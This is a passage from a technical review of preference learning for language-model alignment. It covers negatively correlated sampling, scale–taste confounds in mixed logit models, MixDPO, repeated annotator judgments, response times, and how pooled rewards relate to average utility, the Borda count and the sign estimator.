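The lack of variety matters more for learning. At least one response expressed traditional values in only 15% of sets of four independent samples. If every response had the same chance $q$ of doing so, then $1-(1-q)^4 = 0.15$ and $q$ would be about 4%. A developer who collected 10,000 ordinary pairs would then have fewer than 800 in which only one response expressed traditional values. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably increase this variety, because different words can express the same values.

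Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of that kind less likely. To do this, they asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

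They then tested whether this helps a model learn. For the PRISM prompts, they had GPT-4o play an annotator who always prefers one of the four values. The table gives results for a small Llama model that they trained first on the responses GPT-4o chose and then with direct preference optimisation. Each figure shows how often the trained model's responses expressed the annotator's preferred value better than the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

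| Value that the annotator prefers | Independent samples from one model | Independent samples from 21 models | Negatively correlated samples from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Asking one model for variety worked much better than sampling from 21 models. Across all the training methods and both sizes of Llama, negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was an attempt to steer the small model towards survival values with examples in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the results, and it agreed with human labels only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. But it scored all three datasets, so its errors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

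The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by real annotators. In the first turn of each conversation, three responses are negatively correlated and the fourth is ordinary. In later turns, all four are negatively correlated. The researchers supplied the first prompt in some conversations, and at least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 such prompts. Annotators write all the prompts after the first turn.

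Negatively correlated sampling resembles an experimental design in that it puts options that people disagree about into the same choice set. But the researcher doesn't decide which values appear or keep the rest of the text the same. A model that has to show diverse values may also include them where they don't belong, which could explain the irrelevant mentions of sustainability in Community Alignment. In the survey, the researchers controlled the values by selecting the responses themselves, but they did so for only 60 prompts.

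## Inconsistent judgments and real disagreement

When two annotators choose differently between the same two responses, they may have different preferences, or one of them may have clicked without much thought. A developer who can't tell which is the case may personalise answers to a preference that doesn't exist or discard one that does. Economists face the same problem with survey answers and have disagreed about whether a better model can solve it.

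### Stronger tastes or fewer distractions

Suppose a second commuter weighs a minute at −0.2 and a euro at −1, twice the first commuter's weights. Both value a minute at 20 cents, but in task 2 the second commuter takes the car 88% of the time and the first 73%. The second commuter may care twice as much about time and money, or may care about them equally but be half as affected by rain, heavy bags and everything else the form leaves out.

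No number of choices can decide between these explanations. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give the reason. With $\beta_n$ for a person's tastes and $\mu_n$ for their scale, utility is

$$U_{nj} = \beta_n^{\top}x_j + \frac{1}{\mu_n}\,\varepsilon_{nj}, \qquad\text{or, multiplied by } \mu_n, \qquad U_{nj} = (\mu_n\beta_n)^{\top}x_j + \varepsilon_{nj}.$$

Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which option ranks highest, so the two equations describe the same behavior. From choices alone, we can estimate only the product $\mu_n\beta_n$, not either factor separately.

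This confound doesn't affect the value of time, because dividing one weight by the other cancels the scale. It becomes a problem when a researcher compares the size of different people's weights, as a developer does when asking how strongly annotators prefer a response.

### The generalised multinomial logit

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to separate scale from taste with a richer model. They described an argument that much of the apparent variation in people's weights is a pure scale effect, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others. Their model gives each person random tastes and a random scale. In its simpler form, the weights are $\mu_n\beta_n$, where $\mu_n$ follows a lognormal distribution with mean 1 and the tastes $\beta_n$ are usually independent and normal. On all ten of their data sets, models with a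 random scale scored better than the ordinary mixed logit on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, answered that the better fit proves nothing about scale. The product of a lognormal and a normal variable has a more flexible distribution than a normal variable alone, and that flexibility could explain the improvement. They tested this on a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes described by time and cost. The table shows each model's log-likelihood, where a value closer to zero means a better fit.

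| Assumed tastes | Without a separate scale | With a random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | −9,663.57 | −9,367.48 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,653.97 | −9,347.30 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.84 | −9,326.45 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.70 | −9,323.86 |

A random scale improves the fit by about 300 units when tastes are normal, but by only 3 units when they are correlated lognormal. The larger gain is therefore weaker evidence that people differ in scale than it appears. The product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so with lognormal tastes the random scale can't change the shape of the distribution. It can only add correlation, which the model in the last row already has.

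The algebra is short. If the tastes for time and cost are independent, the logarithms of the two weights share only the term $\ln\mu_n$, and therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ln \mu_n\beta_{n,\text{time}},\ \ln \mu_n\beta_{n,\text{cost}}\big) = \operatorname{Var}(\ln\mu_n).$$

A positive covariance between the two log weights can thus be relabelled as variation in scale if the covariance is no larger than either variance. When a model with independent tastes and a random scale is fitted to the Danish data, scale accounts for about 95% of the variation in the log weight on time. A model with correlated tastes and no separate scale fits equally well. In that model, the log weights have a correlation of about 0.75, meaning that people who mind long trips also tend to mind high costs.

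Hess and Train extend the argument to other models, including latent class models with an added scale term. In their example, a researcher finds a correlation of 0.3 between how much people care about rebates on efficient appliances and how much they care about cheap loans for them. Some people respond to any good offer, which pushes the correlation up. Others dislike borrowing and want the rebate instead, which pushes it down. Differences in scale also push it up, and the researcher can't tell how much each of the three contributes to the estimate.

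Hess, Rose and Train are right on the narrow point that a good fit cannot prove that people differ in how consistently they choose. People surely do differ in this way, and the generalised model may still predict well, but showing the difference takes evidence from outside the pattern of choices. Hess and Rose name two kinds. A researcher can link scale to something measured, such as a feature of the respondent or the task, or add a second measurement, such as signs of how engaged people were with the survey.

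Measured characteristics may be correlated with tastes as well as scale, so they need to be used with care. The best candidate for separating the two is a factor that affects attention but not tastes. For example, if the software shuffles the tasks and all of a commuter's weights shrink by the same proportion towards the end, fatigue is a better explanation than the commuter suddenly caring less about both time and money.

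### A careful annotator who looks careless

Hess and Train define differences in scale as differences in how much people respond to factors outside the model. A choice experiment has few such factors because the respondent sees little besides the attributes. An annotator, however, reads two whole texts, and the network may fail to capture much of what is in them.

Suppose two equally careful annotators both give clarity a weight of 1, but one ignores accuracy and the other, a fact-checker, gives it a weight of 3. The reward model has a feature for clarity but none for accuracy. The difference in accuracy between two responses has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to clarity. When one response is two units clearer, the first annotator picks it 88% of the time and the fact-checker only 72%. The fact-checker's estimated weight on clarity is therefore about half the other annotator's,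 so the fact-checker appears to have a low scale.

If the developer then switches to a network that does capture accuracy, the fact-checker becomes the more predictable of the two, even though the clicks are the same. An estimate of an annotator's noise therefore depends partly on how good the reward model is.

### Random preference strength in MixDPO

*MixDPO* brings the mixed logit into direct preference optimisation. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Ordinary direct preference optimisation sets the probability of the click to $\sigma(\mu\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $\mu$ is fixed, here at 0.1. *MixDPO* treats $\mu$ as the strength of the preference and averages over a distribution of strengths:

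$$P(\text{click}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\sigma(\mu\Delta)\big].$$

The distribution is either lognormal or gamma, and training adjusts its parameters along with the language model's. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting models' answers with those of the same model before preference training, on 425 prompts per dataset. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answer.

| Training data | Model | Fixed strength | Lognormal | Gamma |
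|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic's HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic's HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The headline gain is 11.2 points, from the gamma version on PRISM with Pythia, but in a fuller set of results in the same paper, the gain for that setting is 5.3 points (64.0% against 58.7%). All the statistically significant gains in the table come from Pythia, and the gamma version does much worse than the standard method on Anthropic's data. The gains also may not come from learning the distribution. In the fuller results for PRISM and Pythia, a lognormal distribution with parameters fixed in advance won 63.5% of the time, while the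 version that learned them at the paper's preferred rate won 61.0%.

The learned distribution is also hard to interpret as preference strength. *MixDPO* draws a new strength for every comparison and doesn't use annotator identities, so ten choices by one person get ten unrelated draws. After averaging over the draws, the choice probability depends only on $\Delta$, through a curve that rises more gradually than the logistic one. In effect, the method fits a single reward to everyone and replaces the logistic curve with another, which is a special case of the unknown curve $\Phi$ that Kallus allows.

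The new curve reduces the penalty for surprising clicks. Suppose the strength is 0.2 for half the comparisons and nearly zero for the other half. If the language model favors one response by 50 and the annotator picks the other, a fixed strength of 0.1 gives that click a probability of 0.7% and a penalty of 5.0. With the mixture, the probability is 25% and the penalty is 1.4. Such clicks could come from people with weak preferences, from a minority with strong opposite preferences, or from slips of the mouse, and a wide distribution of strengths fits all three explanations.

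The scale of $\mu$ is again confounded with the scale of $\Delta$. Doubling $\Delta$ and halving every $\mu$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and a flexible language model can double $\Delta$ by moving further from its starting point. The level of $\mu$ therefore depends on where training starts and how long it runs. *MixDPO* presents the variance of $\mu$ as a measure of how much preferences vary in a dataset, and finds it generally highest for Community Alignment and lowest for Anthropic's data. In the gamma version, however, the mean of $\mu$ is also lower on Anthropic's data, and the variance falls with the mean even if the relative spread stays the same. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would remove this dependence on scale, though the result could still reflect errors or missing features.

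### Annotators with a rationality score

Other methods attach the scale to people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward $r$ and that annotators differ in "rationality", which depends on recorded characteristics $z$ such as age:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\big(\mu(z)\,[\,r(B)-r(A)\,]\big), \qquad \mu(z) = \psi_0(z) + \gamma^{\top}\psi(z).$$

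The researcher fixes $\psi_0$ in advance and estimates $\gamma$ together with the weights in $r$. Without $\psi_0$, halving $\gamma$ and doubling the reward would leave the predicted clicks unchanged. Fixing $\psi_0$ sets the units of the reward, and the recorded characteristics then provide the kind of evidence that Hess and Rose accept. Liu and colleagues use the model to put confidence intervals around rewards, so a developer can choose the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest point estimate.

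The model's weakness is that it assumes all annotators share one reward. Suppose most annotators like detailed answers, but those over 60 reliably prefer short ones. The model can fit the older group's choices with a rationality of −1. Liu and colleagues interpret a rationality of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behavior, but these annotators are as consistent as the others and have different preferences.

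A developer with enough data can check whether two groups differ in scale or in taste by fitting separate weights to each group. If they differ only in scale, one group's weights are the other's multiplied by a single positive number. The check also works on unnamed learned features, because mixing the features leaves proportional weights proportional. If older annotators have the opposite weight on length and the same weight on everything else, the groups differ in taste and a rationality score is the wrong tool. Proportional weights are weaker evidence of a difference only in scale, since they could also arise from tastes that happen to be proportional or from features the network misses.

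### Asking the same person twice

The logit model discussed so far can explain the same choices in too many ways. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) drop the logit and ask what different kinds of data could show under almost any model. They assume that each person has a stable probability of preferring response A, of preferring B, and of having no strict preference. They also assume that when the interface forces a choice, people with no strict preference choose A or B with equal probability.

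If clicks by the same person can't be linked, the data on a pair reveal only the overall share who choose A. An even split can come from people who are indifferent, from two opposed camps, or from people whose preference changes from moment to moment. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous forced choices can reliably tell these populations apart, however many clicks there are.

Asking each person twice reveals more. Let $p_n$ be the probability that person $n$ chooses A, with average $\bar p$. Two different people disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. One person's two answers disagree with probability $2p_n(1-p_n)$, and averaging that over people and subtracting gives

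$$\underbrace{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{two people}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[2p_n(1-p_n)]}_{\text{one person, twice}} = 2\operatorname{Var}(p_n).$$

The difference measures lasting disagreement between people, excluding the randomness in each person's answers. If half the annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, A's overall share is 50%, and a person asked the same question twice gives the same answer $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. If every annotator chose A with probability 0.5, A's share would still be 50%, but a person would repeat their answer only 50% of the time.

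Repeats can't separate indifference from wavering, because both give answers that agree half the time. An option to say "no preference" can, if people use it honestly:

| Population | Choose A when forced | Same answer twice | Use "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps, 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 82% | 0% |
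| Half indifferent, a quarter always A, a quarter always B | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Each row calls for a different response from the developer. If people split into two camps, personalisation makes sense. If they waver, averaging more clicks will show which way they lean, if they lean at all. If they are indifferent, more forced choices are a waste of money. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues found that repeats and abstentions together were enough to choose the right response reliably, but with either one alone, two of the cases were confused with each other. All their tests used simulated data that matched the theory.

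Real annotators may violate the main assumption that a person's second answer is independent of the first. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so indifferent people who remember their answers would look like two groups with opposing preferences. Indifferent people may also break ties with a fixed rule, such as picking the longer response, which would look like a lasting preference when the question is repeated. Spacing the repeats apart helps with the memory problem, but only the abstain option helps with tie-breaking.

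Having thirty people answer the same pair twice would usually be enough to distinguish 82% agreement from 50%. The subtraction also holds for averages over many pairs, so a developer who only wants to know how much of the disagreement in a dataset is lasting doesn't need thirty repeats of any one pair.

Annotators who share the same values can still have a lasting disagreement if they interpret a criterion differently. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent but will keep disagreeing with one who reads it as "kind".

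### Removing inconsistent annotators

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people also score responses on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions.

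The researchers read and sorted the 44 cases. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14 the person seemed to have built a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored the same noncommittal answer 87 and later 54. The answer was about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and it may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only cases chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't measure how common inconsistency is.

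In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts ask for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the observations, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators may have seen differences that the researcher considered trivial.

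Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim concerns what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. They report that this flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points. Both figures need qualification:

- The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, with the consistent half giving higher harm ratings. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half of that, or 6.6 points.
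- The flips come from a simulation that draws five annotators per prompt. A more detailed account of it gives counts: 17 prompts flipped when only consistent annotators voted, and 11 flipped when only inconsistent ones did. It is hard to match these counts with a single figure of 18.6%. The 11 flips also suggest that changing the pool in either direction overturns some close votes.

A more basic objection is that this measure of inconsistency uses ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. It compares the variance of an annotator's ratings within the theme with the variance of randomly chosen ratings by the same person. If one annotator rates five privacy prompts between 90 and 100, and another rates three of them near 10 and two near 90 because those two name a private individual, the second may well count as less consistent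 despite having read the prompts more closely.

The measure could therefore penalise people who draw distinctions within a theme and reward those who condemn everything in it. This may partly explain the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating. A developer who used the measure to filter annotators could make a model more cautious by removing a real, more permissive view.

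Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so filtering probably wouldn't remove a particular social group. But it can still remove an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid signal along with noise, and that nobody has shown it improves the resulting reward model.

Their practical advice is better than their filter. They suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Fifteen to twenty repeats per person would give a reasonable estimate of that person's consistency. An abstain option would also have let the annotator who had no view about "Hi there!" say so.

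### What response times add

Even with repeats, a person who picks A 73% of the time may prefer it mildly and choose with care, or prefer it strongly and choose in haste. The time they take could help to separate the two. Psychologists often describe a quick decision with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence wanders randomly up and down until it reaches a threshold, $b$ for option A or $-b$ for option B. The average speed towards A, called the drift $v$, is the difference in utility. The probability of choosing A and the average time taken are

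$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

The choice probability depends only on the product $bv$, which is the scale–taste confound again. The average time also depends on the ratio $b/v$, so choices and times together determine both $b$ and $v$. An annotator with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.5 picks A 73% of the time and takes 0.9 units of time on average. One with a threshold of 2 and a drift of 0.25 also picks A 73% of the time but takes 3.7 units on average. Comparisons between people still depend on the model's assumption that the random wandering is equally strong in everyone.

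In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) apply this to anonymous annotators who each make a single choice. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, multiply each by a weight that depends on the time taken, and average over people. They prove that this average equals the average utility difference in the population, whatever the distribution of tastes. If the threshold is unknown, they estimate it mainly from the fastest answers.

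This doesn't contradict Saravanan and colleagues, whose impossibility result covers data with choices alone. But the proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, and therefore the same scale. This assumption rules out differences in caution, which response times might have measured if the data identified each person and included several of their choices.

The method did well on simulated data and on an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Echenique and colleagues had no annotation data to test it on, because the standard datasets don't record response times. These times would be easy to log but harder to use. An annotator may spend a minute reading two responses and a second deciding, so most of the recorded time would reflect the length of the responses and the annotator's reading speed.

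Careless clicks would also be a problem. An answer given in a very short time $t$ gets a weight of roughly $b/t$, because a quick choice is taken to show a strong preference. The answers of an annotator who clicks on the longer response without reading either would then count for more than anyone else's. A developer could show some of those pairs to the same people again to find out whether quick answers reflect conviction or haste.

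## What one reward fitted to everyone's judgments measures

Repeats, abstentions and response times can show what individual annotators want, but developers usually fit one reward to all the clicks as if a single person had made them. It would be natural to read this pooled reward as the benefit of a response to the average user. Economists call that benefit population-average utility, the mean over people of the utility $u_n(y)$ that each derives from option $y$:

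$$\bar u(y) = \mathbb{E}_n[u_n(y)].$$

A pooled reward generally estimates something else, and the two can disagree even about which of two responses is better.

### The case for the average, and the objections

Economists have mostly judged social outcomes by adding up people's utilities since John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025, *The Sign Estimator*). The theorem assumes that each person chooses between gambles by expected utility, and that society does too. It also assumes that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Society must then rank gambles by the sum of people's utilities. Annotators judge definite texts rather than gambles, so the theorem supports averaging their utilities only by analogy.

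Another argument is that choices don't reveal the level of anyone's utility, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities should not change how a rule for combining people's utilities ranks responses. Weighted sums meet this condition, but maximising the utility of the worst-off person does not, because the added constant can change who that person is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums meet it, and uses equal weights.

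They also call the choice of rule a social and policy question, since a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a high average "necessary, but not sufficient". Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, warn that the average can also give a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence, which could be dangerous. Pooling judgments doesn't avoid these questions. Rawat points out that pooling is also a social-choice assumption and doesn't recover a neutral "human preference".

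Averaging also requires a common unit. According to Echenique and colleagues, the average avoids Arrow's theorem because it compares the strength of people's preferences. Under that theorem, no voting rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of fairness conditions. But choices don't separate taste from scale, so if two annotators care equally and one has twice the scale, that annotator counts double in the average. The results below mostly assume that everyone has the same scale.

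### A harmful option that wins most comparisons

Suppose a new style of answer gives 70% of people a gain of 1 and the other 30% a loss of 3. The average change is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the new style makes people worse off on average. Under the logit, it wins this share of comparisons with the old style:

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) = 0.512 + 0.014 = 0.526 .$$

The pooled reward therefore scores the new style higher by $\ln(0.526/0.474) \approx 0.10$. More data won't correct this, because the pooled model already predicts the 52.6% exactly.

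The error comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A gain of 1 raises a person's probability of choosing the new style by 23 percentage points from 50%. A loss of 3 lowers it by 45 points, only about twice as much although the loss is three times as large, and no loss can lower it by more than 50. If the 30% lost 30 instead of 3, the average would be −8.3, but the new style would still win 51.2% of comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) describes the same problem for leaderboards. Single votes from many people show the average win probability, which can be higher for one model while average utility is higher for the other.

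Noise in people's choices can help. If all the utilities were a tenth as large, people would choose almost at random, and their choice probabilities would stay near the middle of the curve, which is nearly straight. The new style would then win 49.5% of comparisons, and the pooled reward would have the right sign.

In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on clicks from its customers, who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which saves most users a little reading but hurts poorer students a lot. In the model behind the example, people always pick the response they prefer, however slight the preference. If choices instead follow the logit, and mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of students and raises it by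 5 for the other 20%, the response that mentions it wins 58% of comparisons, because most students hardly care. If the mention lowers utility by 1 for the 80%, that response wins only 41%, although the average effect is still positive (+0.2).

### Why strong tastes get less weight

A real reward model scores many responses through shared features. Let $d$ be the difference in features between two responses. Person $n$'s utility gap is $\beta_n^{\top}d$ and the pooled reward's gap is $\eta^{\top}d$. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

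$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\eta^{\top}d)\,d\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\beta_n^{\top}d)\,d\big].$$

Aouad and colleagues assume that $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $S$. Stein's lemma then says that $\mathbb{E}[g(d)\,d] = S\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(d)]$ for any smooth function $g$. Applying it to both sides and cancelling $S$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(\eta^{\top}d)\big]\,\eta = \mathbb{E}_n\big[w_n\beta_n\big], \qquad w_n = \mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma'(\beta_n^{\top}d)\big] = \mathbb{E}_d\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big],$$

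where $p_n$ is the probability that person $n$ picks the first response. The factor in front of $\eta$ is a positive number, so it affects only the size of the reward weights. Their direction is that of a weighted average of people's tastes, and each person's weight is the variance of their choices. Someone who is torn over every pair has a weight near 0.25, and someone who nearly always has a clear favorite has a weight near zero.

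For example, suppose clarity and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half the annotators give clarity a weight of 2 and length a weight of −1, and the other half give clarity 0 and length 1. The average weights are 1 for clarity and 0 for length. The first half have stronger tastes, so the pooled reward counts each of them at 0.141, compared with 0.207 for each of the others. A unit of length then adds 0.23 times as much to the pooled reward as a unit of clarity, so the reward favors longer answers even though the average weight on length is zero.

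Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that people with extremely strong preferences have a capped but nonzero influence on the fit, although they conclude that the fit ignores such people. As a taste gets stronger, its weight shrinks towards zero, but the product $w_n\beta_n$ levels off. With independent features of standard deviation 1, the length of that product is 0.21 for a taste vector of length 1 and 0.36 for one of length 4, and it can never exceed 0.40.

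If people's tastes are equally strong, the formula gives everyone equal weight, so the pooled reward has the right direction however much people disagree. The direction is wrong when people who want different things also differ in how strongly they want them. The weights are exact only if the features are normally distributed, and the features of real texts may not be.

### What the Borda count leaves out

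The earlier result that a pooled reward follows the Borda count, ranking responses by average win rate, doesn't need normal features. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved it for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. For people who choose without error, they also show that

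$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_n\big[F_n(u_n(y))\big],$$

where $F_n(u)$ is the share of responses that person $n$ values at $u$ or less. The Borda count thus replaces each utility with its percentile in that person's ranking. A response that would do someone serious harm gets the same percentile as one that is merely their least favorite.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Independence is unlikely for text, because someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike another.

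Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. The last row applies the logit to their utilities:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for the third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

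The pooled reward picks the medium summary, which has the lowest average utility and which nobody likes much.

The researchers looked for similar cases in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The researchers treated the four answers as options and inferred each political group's utilities from how often its members gave each answer. Average utility ranked "not at all likely" first, but the Borda count ranked the next most negative answer first. Across 1,519 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. Respondents never compared these answers in pairs, so the figures depend on the assumed choice model.

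Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for hidden context in Anthropic's annotation data, which contains judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of a safe and a harmful response to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. A model trained only on harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, one trained only on helpfulness 52.4%, and one trained on both 25.1%. They then trained a model that gives each response a distribution of scores, and ranked responses by a very low percentile of that distribution. In one version, this cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. Ranking by a low percentile protects people with strong objections, but the ranking no longer reflects the average judgment.

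### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited data. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same scale $\mu$. At $\mu = 4.6$, a person chooses the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time.

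Some loss is unavoidable if each person gives one judgment. Suppose 10.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.05. The special response has an average utility of 0.105 and the others 0.045. At this scale, however, every comparison comes out even, so the clicks can't show which response is special. Gölz and colleagues use such cases to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

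$$\frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\mu}}{1-e^{-\mu}},$$

which is about 2.34 at $\mu = 4.6$.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. If the language model can move freely away from its starting point, the pooled reward's distortion is above the bound and at most the bound's square, which is 5.5 at this scale. If the developer limits the movement, as is usual, the pooled reward's distortion can grow exponentially with $\mu$, and for some ways of pairing the responses it is unbounded.

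The exponential case requires unusual data, in which nearly all comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of the other responses then mostly reflect how they do against that response rather than how they compare with each other. Developers who draw both responses from the starting model avoid this mismatch, but nobody has yet worked out how large the distortion can be for them.

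Losses on real preferences may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. For each group of people, they divided the utility of the group's best single mix of coffees by the utility the group got. For the worst-served group, this ratio was 1.28 when Nash learning chose one mix for everyone and 1.12 when the four coffees were served equally often, so learning from the whole population made the worst-served group worse off. A method that also used people's age, coffee expertise and other traits to serve different mixes gave 1.08. The study didn't include an ordinary pooled reward.

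### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose to keep a single reward and change only the penalty used in training. Instead of the click's predicted probability, the sign estimator uses only whether the reward picks the same response as the annotator. With $c = 1$ if the annotator clicked B and $c = -1$ if they clicked A, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,c \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,B)-r(x,A)\big)\big].$$

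The sign function jumps at zero, which training algorithms can't handle, so the researchers replace it with a smooth curve that gets steeper as training proceeds.

The method assumes that people's utility gaps are symmetric around the average gap, so that gaps a given amount above the average are as common as gaps the same amount below it. A person's gap is then $\bar g + e$, with $e$ symmetric around zero, and the share of clicks for B is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\bar g + e)]$. By symmetry, this share is one half when $\bar g = 0$, and it rises with $\bar g$. So on every pair, most clicks go to the response with the higher average utility, and a reward that always scores the majority's choice higher ranks responses correctly.

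The annotators who disagreed about clarity and length meet this condition, since the two halves differ from the average by equal and opposite amounts. Together, they choose the clearer response most of the time, whatever its length. The ordinary fitting method gives the wrong result because it also fits the reward to the size of every majority, and no single reward can match all of those sizes here.

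A mixed logit with normally distributed tastes satisfies the symmetry assumption, because any weighted sum of jointly normal tastes is also normal and therefore symmetric around its mean. Economists often use this model, but they also use lognormal tastes, which are skewed. In the Danish survey of route choices described earlier, lognormal tastes for time and cost fitted better than normal ones, so symmetry is a substantial assumption even in choice experiments.

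Aouad and colleagues tested the method with 200 simulated personas based on real people's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each persona and treated the average of these functions as the truth. After both methods were trained on 200,000 simulated judgments, the pooled reward's weights were 63° away from the true average, compared with 41° for the sign estimator's. The pooled reward disagreed with the true average about which response was better in about 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator.

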